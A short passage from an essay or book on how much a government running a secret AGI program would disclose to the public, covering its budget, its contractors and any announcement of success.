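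Officials would probably resist publishing the budget. William Colby, who favored admitting that spy satellites existed in the 1970s, opposed disclosing even a single total for intelligence spending. Sagar quotes his warning to Congress that people would ask what the figure included and why it had gone up or down, and that the answers would soon reveal the agencies' activities. But Britain has published a combined figure for its agencies, and its officials could still refuse to answer further questions.

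Naming the AGI program's contractors is riskier, because it would tell thieves where to look. But the Pentagon has already named the companies whose models it runs on classified networks, so naming the contractors too might reveal little. The department would have a better reason to leave out a small firm that foreign spies had overlooked.

Officials would find the promise to announce success the hardest to accept. A rival might speed up its own program, or attack the American one before falling too far behind. But without such a promise, the admission could soon mislead people, who would believe the government was still trying to build AGI when it had been using it for months.
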